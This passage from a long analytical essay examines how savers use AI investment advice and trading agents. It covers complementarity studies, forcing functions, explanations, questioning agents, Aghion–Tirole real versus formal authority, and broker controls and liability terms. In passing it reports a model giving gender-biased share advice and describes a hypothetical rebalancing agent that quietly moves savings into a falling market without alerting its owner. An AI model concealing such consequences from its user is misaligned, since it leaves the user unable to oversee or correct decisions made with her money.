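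In simulations, average wealth at 60 was around 5% higher when the prompts were written by men, by people with high financial literacy or by people who had already asked an AI about money. Choukhmane and colleagues tested why men were advised to hold more in shares by randomly adding labels such as "I am a man" to prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender. About two-thirds of the gap in recommended holdings of diversified share funds came from differences in what men and women had written. The rest came from the model, which recommended more shares when the same prompt was labelled as a man's.

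A chatbot's user helps to shape the advice she receives, which complicates the weight of advice, a measure that treats advice as coming from outside. If a saver writes that she is worried about the economy, the model tends to recommend fewer shares and more saving. If she then follows the recommendation exactly, her weight of advice is 1, but she is partly following her own worry. A person's judgement, including its weaknesses, can therefore still affect the advice. People who knew less about finance received advice to hold less in shares, and they were probably the least able to tell whether that suited them.

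The simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues assumes that people follow the advice, so it measures the value of the advice and not people's willingness to take it. Studies of robo-advisers provide evidence from real accounts. Choi and colleagues report that Rossi and Utkus (2024) found that investors who used a robo-adviser had better diversification and better returns for the risk they took, with the largest gains among those whose portfolios had been poorly diversified. Choukhmane and colleagues also cite work by D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi as evidence that automated advice can improve financial decisions.

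Among the Korean savers, by contrast, risk-adjusted returns did not differ detectably between the two recommendations. One likely reason is that a robo-adviser is built to diversify and keeps doing so, whereas the savers received a single recommendation from a general-purpose model and altered it as they liked. Even when a robo-adviser improves returns, its customers have not necessarily become better judges of investments.

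According to Choi and colleagues, Bianchi and Brière (2026) found that robo-advice in employee savings plans made investors more attentive and led them to trade more. Research on complacency would suggest the opposite, that people check less often once software monitors their accounts. Advice may work differently from full automation because the saver still has to decide whether to act on a recommendation. But more attention isn't always an improvement. An investor who checks her account every week may notice a real problem, or she may react to ordinary ups and downs and pay for trades she didn't need.

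### Consulting and handing over

People are more willing to hear from an AI than to let it act for them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people in the United States and Britain chose among AI advisers. The study covered everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or stay in and prepare for a work presentation. It did not cover investments.

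The researchers built three advisers for each participant from their answers to a questionnaire about values. One recommended the option that the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons the person cared less about. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite. For someone who puts friendship above achievement, it might advise skipping a party because a friendship lasts longer if nobody is overstretched.

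Participants read three advisers' replies to each of eight dilemmas and said which adviser they would ask. They chose the one that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite option 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the one that shared both their reasons and their decision and 29% for the one that shared only their decision. One hopeful interpretation is that people like an adviser that challenges them in terms they accept, which is close to the Socratic help that Jäger wants from an authority. But the researchers inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire and didn't ask participants what they would do, so some may have picked the "opposite" adviser because they already agreed with it.

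Park and colleagues then described new tasks, such as giving money to charity, screening job applicants and replying to an apology. Participants could now turn down all three advisers, and did so in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, but in 38% when it would act on their behalf in the same tasks. In another set of tasks, which involved drafting a message the participant could edit before sending, they turned down all three 27% of the time. The preference for the adviser with the opposite recommendation also disappeared.

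An investor could hold the same attitude without contradiction. Anna, for example, might enjoy an AI that argues against selling her shares, because she can ignore it, but still refuse to give it access to her account. However, the choices were hypothetical, and in 62% of cases participants were willing to let one of the advisers act without seeing how it would handle the task. Refusing may also be easier in a survey than in a broker's app that could save an evening's work.

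### Informed or displaced

If a person uses advice to inform her judgement, her response should depend on factors relevant to the decision, such as the quality of the advice and her own circumstances. She follows the adviser regardless of these factors if the advice replaces her judgement.

The pension experiment offers slight evidence that savers who revised their portfolios had some sense of when they needed help. They gave the advice about 0.13 more weight if their first portfolio offered less return for its risk than the recommended one. But the researchers didn't assign the starting portfolios, so other differences between the savers might explain the difference in weight.

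The clearest evidence that advice displaces people's own judgement comes from the two experiments that randomly varied something irrelevant to the person's situation. Savers took on more or less risk depending on which model's portfolio they saw, and bank customers followed advice more often when the label mentioned a banker, even though the banker hadn't made it more accurate. The displacement was partial in both experiments. The savers' own portfolios differed by just over a third as much as the two models' portfolios did, and many bank customers followed or rejected the advice regardless of its label.

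An average weight of about 0.5 on AI advice is consistent with AI either extending people's judgement or replacing it, and so are the gains from robo-advisers. A better experiment would give some savers a fact that the AI doesn't have and that makes its recommendation wrong for them, such as that they will need the money for a house next year. If these savers rejected the advice while others followed it, they would be deferring to the AI except where they have information it lacks, as Grundmann and Lange both recommend. If they moved halfway towards the recommendation like everyone else, the AI would have replaced the part of their judgement they most needed to keep.

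## Whether people and AI decide better together

A saver who gives an AI too much weight in some cases and too little in others may still decide better with it than without it. She may even do better than the AI would alone. When the pair does better than both, researchers call it complementarity. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines this as the pair making smaller errors on a task than either the person or the AI makes alone.

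### An example with 100 decisions

Suppose Anna and an AI each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to sell a particular share. The AI turns out to be right on 80 and Anna on 70. Anna sees the AI's answer each time and has the final say.

| Who is right | Decisions | What Anna does | Right answers for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | Agrees with the AI | 60 |
| Only the AI | 20 | Overrides it in 8 | 12 |
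| Only Anna | 10 | Overrides it in 6 | 6 |
| Neither | 10 | Agrees with the AI | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 78 |

Anna would get 70 right alone, and the AI would get 80. Together they get 78, which is better than Anna alone but worse than if she had accepted every answer from the AI. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would get 90.

She overrode the AI in 60% of the disagreements where it was wrong and 40% of those where it was right, so she had some ability to tell when it was wrong. But the AI was right in twice as many of their disagreements as she was, so to match the AI's score alone, she had to override it at twice the rate when it was wrong as when it was right. If she had wrongly overridden it five times instead of eight, the pair would have scored 81 and achieved complementarity.

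The room for improvement also depends on how far their mistakes overlap. Here they are both wrong on ten decisions, and since they agree on those, Anna has no prompt to look again. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on only six, and a perfect chooser would reach 94. If Anna were wrong every time the AI was, a perfect chooser would get 80, and her involvement could only do harm. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), the limits on what a pair can gain depend on how strongly the errors of person and machine are correlated and how well the person can tell when she is right. According to *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), researchers have mostly compared the accuracy of people and language models and paid less attention to whether they make the same mistakes.

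A person and an AI agent answering a yes-or-no question have only two possible answers, but on other questions they can reach an answer that neither of them proposed. For example, Anna might want to keep 70% of her money in shares and the agent might recommend 60%, and while discussing it they might work out that she should first set aside two years' spending in cash.

### What the experiments found

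*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, to compare tasks that were scored differently.

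The pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. On a test with a standard deviation of ten points, the pair would score about two points below its better member. Like Anna in the example, the average participant did better with the AI than without it, but would have done better still by leaving the task to it. In some experiments, people would have done better working without the AI.

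The pairs did worse than their better member by 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options, but better by 0.19 when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, because only 34 results concerned them, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the machine filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person picked an answer.

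It mattered even more who was better alone. Where the person was, the pair beat them both by 0.46. Where the AI was, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design and an AI of the same accuracy on different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

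Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied, as the advisers did at the German savings bank, so a pair's performance depended on how well the person chose between their own answer and the AI's.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, such as programs that sort images or predict defaults. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models, using an almost entirely new set of studies.

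| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Results compared with the person alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Results compared with the better of the two | 370 | 171 |
| Pair against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The newer results show the same pattern. The shortfall looks larger, but the margins of error overlap, and it shrinks to 0.20 when the researchers leave out experiments with unusual results. Fewer than one in ten of the newer results include a measurement of the AI alone. The rest can show that people do better with a chatbot than without one, but not whether the chatbot would do as well on its own.

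The update has its own weaknesses. AI agents found the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI from another company found no wrong figures in its own sample of 30, but different models can miss the same errors. The update covers only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the experiments probably used models that newer ones have since replaced.

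Better models may make complementarity harder. Suppose the AI in the example improves until it is right on 95 decisions, while Anna is still right on 70. If she alone is right on three, the AI alone is right on 28. To improve on the AI's decisions, she would have to find her three among the 31 disagreements, and a few wrong overrides would cancel any gain. Unless she has information the AI lacks, she should let it decide.

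But a person and an AI can still do better together than either does alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order. Some saw only a standard ordering algorithm's recommendation, while others also had a language model that had worked from that recommendation. Participants with the language model scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, a person using the algorithm's recommendation without the language model or the language model using it without a person. However, ordering stock gives much quicker feedback than saving for retirement, so people have more chance to learn when to step in.

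The 2026 update found better results when the person and AI handled different parts of a task, compared both with the person alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. In 2024, only three of the experiments they covered had fixed the division of work in advance.

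Investors have a further reason to divide the work. All these studies score decisions against a right answer, but a question about Anna's goals may not have one, so the AI alone isn't a meaningful comparison there. If she leaves that question to a model, it may apply somebody else's preferences. A 2026 study by Fedyk and others, cited by Choukhmane and colleagues, found that language models' preferences between portfolios resemble those of younger people with high incomes.

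### Teammate or tool

Designers disagree about whether to think of the machine in such a pair as a teammate. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, began with what people need in order to work together, and listed four requirements:

- **A Basic Compact:** they agree, often without saying so, to work towards shared goals and to give a signal before dropping out.
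- **Predictability:** each can tell roughly what the others will do next.
- **Directability:** each can change what the others are doing when conditions or priorities change.
- **Common ground:** they share the relevant knowledge and assumptions, and repair misunderstandings when they notice them.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued in *How to make automated systems team players* that designers must build automated agents from the start so that users can see what the agent is doing and will do next, and can easily redirect it.

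Klein, Woods and colleagues didn't think machines were close to meeting the full list. They wrote that no automation "today or on the horizon" could fully enter into such a compact, though they expected that agents might one day join a team the way a young child or a novice can. Language models hold a conversation far better than the software of 2004, but the paper's warning that an agent may become harder to predict the more it adapts to its user still applies.

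In one of their examples, an autopilot can compensate for ice on a wing without alerting the crew, who learn of the problem only when the system nears its limit and they have to take over in a hurry. A rebalancing agent can hide trouble similarly. Suppose Anna has $120,000, with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds, and shares fall by 30%. The agent sells bonds to buy shares and restore the split, then does the same after another 30% fall. Her app still shows 60/40, but her savings are down to about $80,700, some $2,600 less than if the agent had done nothing. This may be what she asked for, and it will pay off if shares recover. An agent that was a good team player would still alert her after the first fall that it was about to move more of her money into a falling market.

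In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman writes that "computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners." He disagrees with the robotics researcher Matthew Johnson, among others. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues put the interdependence of people and machines at the centre of design, and look towards machines that work less like tools and more like teammates.

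Shneiderman argues that engineers have wrongly treated automation and human control as opposite ends of a single line. A modern camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, yet the photographer decides what to photograph and when. He therefore puts control and automation on separate axes and wants designers to aim for a high level of both, especially for complex, poorly understood tasks. He makes exceptions at the extremes, because an airbag has to work without human input and a person learning the piano wants to play it herself. By this reasoning, the five-level scheme for AI agents, which runs from operator to observer, has the same fault as the older scales.

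Shneiderman also worries that calling software a partner makes it less clear who is responsible for a mistake. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) quotes him as saying that the word also encourages designers to imitate human abilities when they could exploit what computers do differently. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) presents his view as an update of Engelbart's and a rejection of Licklider's picture of the machine as a colleague.

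Under Shneiderman's approach, Anna might use a control panel. She would drag a slider from 70% to 60% in shares and immediately see how much she could lose in a crash and how much tax she would owe on the sale. The software would trade only within the range she had set and log everything it did. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) lists reversible actions among the features of what he calls a supertool. A share sale isn't fully reversible, because the price moves and the tax may remain due, so the preview has to prevent many of the mistakes that an "undo" button would correct in other software.

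An agent built on the ideas of Klein, Woods and colleagues would do more on its own initiative. It would keep a record of what Anna was saving for. If she mentioned that her office might close, it would point out that her plan was based on eight more years of salary and suggest that they reconsider the 60%.

Critics of Shneiderman say that he confuses being a teammate with imitating a human. A machine can be a teammate just by cooperating with people on problems neither can solve alone. If that is all the word means, much of the disagreement disappears, because both sides want the user to see what the machine is doing and be able to change it. They still disagree about whether the person or the machine should raise questions about goals. Anna's control panel works well if she opens it, but she may not look at it for years. An agent that starts the conversation avoids that problem but also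 gains influence over the answer. How much depends on whether it recommends something, explains it, presents evidence or asks a question.

### Asking for the user's answer first

A "cognitive forcing function" is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes a person think. Doctors have long used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether such steps would stop people from accepting bad AI advice.

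In one study, 199 people looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, along with an explanation. Others first went through one of three forcing steps: they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The results for finding the right ingredient were as follows.

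| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | With a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps made people less likely to follow bad advice, though they still followed it almost half the time. There was no clear difference between the three steps, including between asking users for their answer first and making them wait.

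The overall scores, however, hardly changed. The participants with a forcing step gained 19 points on the quarter of the meals where the AI was wrong, which should have raised their total by nearly five points. It rose by only one, so they probably lost about five points on the meals where the AI was right. Both groups also scored well below the 75% they would have got by copying every AI suggestion. The steps made people rely less on the AI but barely improved their accuracy, so they are worth using only if following the AI's mistakes is unusually harmful.

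People also found the versions with a forcing step more complex. On average, they were only slightly less willing to use those versions again, and that difference could be due to chance. But participants who liked or trusted a system more did worse when its suggestion was wrong. A company that picks the version its customers like best may therefore pick the one that protects them least from wrong suggestions.

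Buçinca and colleagues also measured participants' "need for cognition", roughly how much a person enjoys thinking hard, to see who benefited. When the AI was wrong, the steps helped both people who enjoy hard thinking and those who enjoy it less to find the right ingredient. But for the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, the share of correct answers rose from 2% to 11% in the first group and only from 3% to 6% in the second, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. If this carries over to financial decisions, forcing steps will most help customers who would have thought about the decision anyway.

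Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending users against manipulative chatbots, reports a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among participants with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What?* (2026), which examines the roles people assign to language models in decisions, cites work in which forcing steps worsened automation bias, and mentions doctors who stopped responding to constant alerts.

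*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant recent test for trading agents. It studied a system that, like many agents, showed users a list of steps it proposed to take. The researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, each with a plan and draft from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and planted a mistake in three of the plans. One group answered questions about what the plan took for granted. Another picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third did both exercises, and a control group did neither.

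People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who asked "what if", but neither group differed detectably from the control group. In the raw figures, the group that looked for assumptions judged the drafts most accurately. After the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, it was the least accurate, with less than half the control group's odds of a correct judgement. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions exercise, but their data don't establish that it is better than no exercise. Participants rated doing both exercises as more helpful than doing either one, although doing both brought no detectable improvement, so user satisfaction is again a poor guide to whether an exercise works.

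The simplest forcing step for an investing agent would be to ask Anna what split she wants, and why, before showing her its own recommendation. This would at least leave a record of her own view. The agent might also ask what the plan assumes about when she will need the money. She could answer both questions at an annual review. If the agent made 250 trades a year and asked for her answer before each one, and each answer took three minutes, she would spend twelve and a half hours a year answering. The agent couldn't trade while she slept, and she would soon type anything just to dismiss the question.

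### Explaining the recommendation

An explanation should help a user see when the AI has reasoned badly. Earlier studies found that explanations improved people's performance, but the AI in those studies was so much better than the participants that they would have done best to copy it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore matched the AI's accuracy to that of ordinary people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test.

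In every version of the experiment, people and the AI did better together than either did alone. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. Together they were right 89% of the time when participants saw only the AI's answer and how confident it was, and 88% when participants also saw an explanation that highlighted the words behind the answer. Explanations written by experts did no better than the confidence score.

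On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the overall change was small. The explanations encouraged people to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining both possible answers whenever the AI had low confidence. People then agreed with its low-confidence answers less often, but they weren't significantly more accurate, perhaps because they could suspect a mistake without knowing the right answer.

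The 2026 update from Vaccaro and colleagues seems to conflict with this, because it found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave an explanation. Both findings could be correct. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will improve their scores, even a persuasive explanation that nobody checks.

Some explanations do help people check an AI's answers. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Some of an investing agent's claims are that easy to check. Suppose it tells Anna that the shares it wants to sell cost her $8,000 and are now worth $12,000, so she will owe $600 at a tax rate of 15%. She can compare the purchase price with an old statement and do the sum in two minutes. But if the agent explains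 that 60% in shares suits someone of her age and goals, checking the claim takes almost as much work as choosing the split from scratch.

A confidence score is quicker to read than an explanation, and it helped the beer and book judges just as much. But a score is only as reliable as the record behind it, and an agent has few past crashes on which to test its forecasts of the next one. If an agent writes a page explaining each of 250 trades, Anna will either spend her evenings reading the pages or skip them. If she skips them, the explanations only make the agent look more careful.

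### Giving evidence without a recommendation

An AI system's explanation is usually a defence of the answer it recommends. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls this approach "recommend and defend" and contrasts it with evaluative AI, which Miller proposed in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). In evaluative AI, the user picks an option that interests her, and the system gives her the evidence for and against it. The system may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it doesn't have to say which is best. This is close to the adviser Woods wanted in 1985.

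*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) ran two experiments comparing this design with a recommendation plus an explanation, and with an explanation alone. Participants given evidence for and against made more accurate decisions than those given a recommendation. They relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but were also slightly more likely to reject it when it was right. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), a second study of the idea, found that participants given evidence for and against took no longer to decide.

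This worked better than the forcing steps, since it improved accuracy overall and not only on the AI's mistakes. But participants also focused more on the evidence in front of them than on what they already knew. That may have helped in the experiment, but an investor's own knowledge often matters more. If the system lists evidence about volatility, fees and tax, Anna may give too little thought to her leaking roof because it isn't on the list.

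An evaluative version of her agent could set out the choice between keeping 70% in shares and returning to 60%:

| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 70% | No tax now; more growth if shares keep rising | A 30% fall would cost $25,200 |
| Return to 60% | A 30% fall would cost $21,600 | Tax on the sale; less growth if shares keep rising |

It could leave a blank row for facts about her life that it doesn't have. It would still influence her through the evidence it showed, as an agent that selects her news would.

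Evaluative AI suits a user who wants to make the decision herself and is choosing between a few options that differ in ways she cares about. It is much less useful for choosing among several thousand funds, where Anna would want the software to narrow the list. It also makes little sense to present evidence for and against each small order, since she already settled the matter by choosing 60%.

### An AI that asks questions

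Evidence helps only after the user has noticed a decision to make. Aporia, a programming assistant, addresses this by asking its user questions about what the program should do. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), Aporia's users most often said that its questions had drawn their attention to a decision, while users of Claude Code, a standard coding agent, mainly relied on what they already knew. One participant said that without the questions they would have missed at least five decisions.

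Four participants found some of the questions irrelevant, and one of the four said they were sometimes too detailed and sometimes too obvious. But useful questions seemed to make planning less tiring, because answering a question about a choice is easier than thinking of the choice oneself. Questions may therefore take less effort than a forcing step that requires the user to give a complete answer.

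Other researchers have applied the idea to personal decisions. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) presents an agent that asks about a person's gut feelings, then about relevant experience, including other people's, and outside constraints. In *Why This and Not That?* (2026), 62 people facing a big life decision first wrote down all their thoughts without help, and the agent joined in only when they had nothing to add. This order combines questioning with an answer-first step and lets researchers separate what people thought of on their own from what the agent drew out of them.

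In *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026), students examined a climate question with an AI assistant that asked for evidence, raised arguments they had missed and had them compare options against stated criteria, but would not make the decision for them. The researchers counted how often each student checked the assistant's claims against the sources provided. That count is a more direct measure of whether people still use their own judgement than their ratings of how helpful the tool was.

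A questioning agent would suit Anna best on the point where Shneiderman and his opponents disagree, because it could ask about her goals without proposing a new split. If she said that she now hopes to stop work at 60, it could ask how she would pay for the years before her pension begins. Evidence about shares and bonds would not have led her to consider that question.

Questions can steer people too. "How would you feel if you missed the next rally?" and "How would you feel if you lost $25,200?" both invite reflection, but the first encourages buying and the second encourages caution. A broker that earns more when customers trade has a reason to prefer the first. A designer could reduce the problem by having the agent ask both questions and letting customers see the full list.

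The agent also needs to limit its questions. Anna hired it partly because she didn't want to think about her portfolio every week. If she has given a clear instruction such as "Return to 60/40", further questions about her feelings only delay the trade. The agent could save them for the yearly review and for news that might change the plan, such as a lost job, a new dependant or a large withdrawal. Otherwise, it would trade within the limits she had set or ask her to approve trades it had already worked out.

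## Who decides when the user only approves

When an agent works out a trade and asks Anna to approve it, she has the right to refuse but may still have little control over what happens. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the recognised right to decide formal authority, and effective control over the decision real authority. They were writing about companies, where shareholders have rights over the board of directors but top executives may dominate it, and the executives in turn often accept whatever projects their divisions propose.

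### Approving without checking

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate choose among several projects that look identical at first, at least one of which would be disastrous. Each can put effort into investigating, and learns either what every project is worth or nothing. If the boss learns the facts, she picks the project she likes best. Otherwise she won't choose blindly, because she might pick the disastrous one, but she does better to accept the subordinate's proposal if he has the facts and their interests aren't too far apart. She could overrule him at any time, but he has real authority whenever he is informed and she isn't.

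The share of decisions that the subordinate settles is therefore

(1 − chance that the boss is informed) × chance that the subordinate is informed.

Suppose Anna investigates 10% of her agent's proposals thoroughly enough to judge them, and the agent has the information it needs for 95% of them. The agent then settles 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, or about 86%, of the decisions, although Anna approves every trade that goes through. If the agent makes 250 proposals a year and she needs five minutes to investigate each one, she can reduce the agent's share of the decisions as follows.

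| Proposals Anna investigates | Decisions the agent settles | Her time per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 2 hours |
| 25% | 71% | 5 hours |
| 50% | 48% | 10 hours |
| 90% | 10% | 19 hours |

Five minutes is optimistic for anything harder than spotting a wrong quantity.

Approving proposals without examining them can be sensible. How often it leaves Anna worse off depends on how often the option the agent favours is also the best one for her. The agent settles 86 of every 100 decisions. If its favoured option is best for her 95% of the time, about four of those 86 will be worse for her than they could have been, and at 60% about 34 will be. In the model, a boss investigates less when she trusts her subordinate's aims and when he is well informed, so a customer who wrongly believes that her broker's agent shares her aims will check it too little.

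The 86% figure weights all decisions equally. If Anna investigates the 10% of proposals that involve 70% of the money, the agent settles only about 29% of the decisions by value. Her original instruction also matters, because if it is vague, the choice of split can be one of the decisions she approves without checking.

Even an uninformed boss has some power. Aghion and Tirole note that if one of the likely projects would harm her, she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate rules that project out. This works only if the subordinate can give her "hard" information, which she can verify at once. Anna could refuse any sale unless the agent shows the tax due, the original purchase price and the cash she would have left, with links to her broker's statements. An assurance that the sale fits her goals is "soft" information, which she can't verify.

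In the model, a boss also has a reason to avoid overruling her subordinate too often. A subordinate who expects to be overruled gains less from investigating, so he investigates less. This reason doesn't apply to an AI agent, which can read the same company reports however often Anna rejects its proposals, so the main drawback of checking them is the time it takes her.

### When better AI weakens effort

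Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted this model to a company that must give the final say to either an employee or an AI. The other can still report what it has found. The AI finds the best option with a known probability and without extra effort, while the employee has to work for an answer. The employee works less as the AI improves, because the work is less likely to make a difference. The employee also works less when the AI has the final say. Athey and colleagues describe the danger as people falling "asleep at the wheel".

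As a result, a company can be worse off with a better AI. Suppose the company's best option is worth 100 to it and the employee's favourite is worth 90. In a simple version of the model in which the AI has the final say, the employee's chance of finding an answer falls by one percentage point for every point the AI's chance rises.

| AI finds an answer | Employee finds an answer | Average value to the company |
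|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90 |
| 50% | 50% | 73 |
| 80% | 20% | 84 |
| 95% | 5% | 95 |

The AI has to succeed about 89% of the time before the company does better with it than without it. If the employee has the final say, the threshold is 90%.

Athey and colleagues conclude that a company might deliberately use an unreliable AI to keep its employees alert. It might even choose what they call an antagonistic AI, whose recommendations employees dislike so much that they do their own research to avoid them. If the AI is good enough, the company should let it decide and work towards replacing the employee. If the AI is weaker but employees share the company's aims and don't reduce their effort much, the employees should keep the final say while the company keeps improving the AI. These results are theoretical, and the paper doesn't measure how much people actually reduce their effort.

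The case for a worse AI doesn't apply to private investors. The company in the model ignores the employee's effort when it counts its own gains, but Anna makes the effort herself and also lives with the results. If she knows how reliable her agent is and adjusts her effort sensibly, a better agent always leaves her better off, because she makes less effort only when the time she saves is worth more to her than the accuracy she gives up. But she may overestimate the agent, perhaps after two months of clean notices, and make too little effort. A broker could address that by publishing the agent's error rate, which would help her more than a worse agent would.

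### The controls on offer

The platforms' controls differ in what the user knows when she makes a choice and how long she has to make it.

| Control | Example | What the user knows | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account or spending cap | Robinhood, Coinbase | Roughly how much is at risk, but not which trades will follow | Unlimited, in advance |
| Fixed rules, tested on past prices | SoFi's Composer | The rules and how they would have done | Unlimited, in advance |
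| One approval before the agent starts | Public | The task and its conditions | Unlimited, in advance |
| Approval of each trade | Robinhood's in-app agents | The order and any reasons the agent gives | Until the opportunity passes |
| Notice after each trade, with an off switch | Robinhood | What the agent has already done | None before the trade |

Caps work even while the user is asleep. According to Finder, in February 2026 an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency and instead sent its entire holdings, which it valued at about $250,000, although its builder had told it to "make no mistakes". The bot wasn't connected to any of these platforms, but a cap on the size of each transfer would have contained that kind of error.

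However, a cap doesn't make the trades any better. An agent limited to $1,000 per trade can still make 20 pointless trades in a day. A separate account also protects less as the agent manages more of the money, since an agent that manages all of Anna's $120,000 needs all of it in the account. Webull, another American broker, connects agents directly to the customer's main account, and Finder found no mention of a separate account in Webull's disclosures.

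Users can best predict what an agent will do when it follows fixed rules, and a test on past prices shows how those rules would have performed. But a good past result may be luck. If a worthless strategy has a one-in-20 chance of reaching a certain result, about 100 out of 2,000 worthless strategies will reach it. A customer who picks from the top of such a list has plenty of information, but most of it reflects chance.

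Public's customers approve an agent once, which gives them time to think, but their approval can go out of date. Approving each trade would keep their decisions current, though often with little time to make them. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss investigates less when a proposal will soon lose its value, and may approve it without checking at all. If an agent proposes buying a share ten minutes before the market closes, Anna has time to read the order but not the reports behind it. A proposal to rebalance can usually wait a week, so the software could give her that long to answer.

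Notifying a user after a trade resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without permission and the boss can step in later at a cost. If it costs Anna $200 to reverse a trade, she has no reason to reverse a mistake that will cost her $150. In *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999), Baker, Gibbons and Murphy argue that formal authority stays at the top because a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. Brokers could make a similar point about customers who can disconnect an agent at any time, but disconnecting it only prevents future trades, and Anna can't fully undo a trade it has already made.

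### Who bears the agent's mistakes

Finder compared the disclosures of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull, and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer.

| Platform | Terms reported by Finder |
|---|---|
| Robinhood | The customer assumes all risk for the agent's trades |
| Public | The customer alone must judge whether a strategy is suitable and verify the instructions before switching the agent on |
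| SoFi's Composer | The investor makes the ultimate decision on every trade |
| Coinbase for Agents | Output may be inaccurate and isn't investment advice; the customer takes full responsibility for trading |
| Webull | The customer alone must verify orders and monitor positions; Webull accepts no liability for losses from AI-directed decisions |

Coinbase's separate automated adviser is a registered fiduciary, so it must act in the customer's interest, and it needs her approval before it acts. Even with this adviser, according to Finder, the customer takes full responsibility for her trading.

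The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) covers up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 for cash, if an American broker fails and customers' assets go missing. It doesn't cover bad advice or a fall in an investment's value, so it wouldn't compensate Anna if her agent bought a share that collapsed while her broker was solvent.

SoFi's statement that the investor makes the ultimate decision on every trade is accurate for some customers. If Anna writes a rule that restores a 60/40 split whenever shares pass 65%, she has made each later decision in advance, and the software carries it out. If she picks another user's strategy within seconds because it did well last year, she has decided whom to follow, but she may not be able to explain why it sells on a particular day. The statement would be least accurate for a customer who gives an outside agent a vague goal and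 turns off approval, because the agent then chooses both what to invest in and when to trade.

If that customer turns approval back on, she has formal authority over each trade but real authority only over the trades she examines. In each of these cases, the terms can still settle who pays for a loss, but they are poor evidence of who made the decision, because people can accept responsibility for decisions they don't control.

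### American regulators

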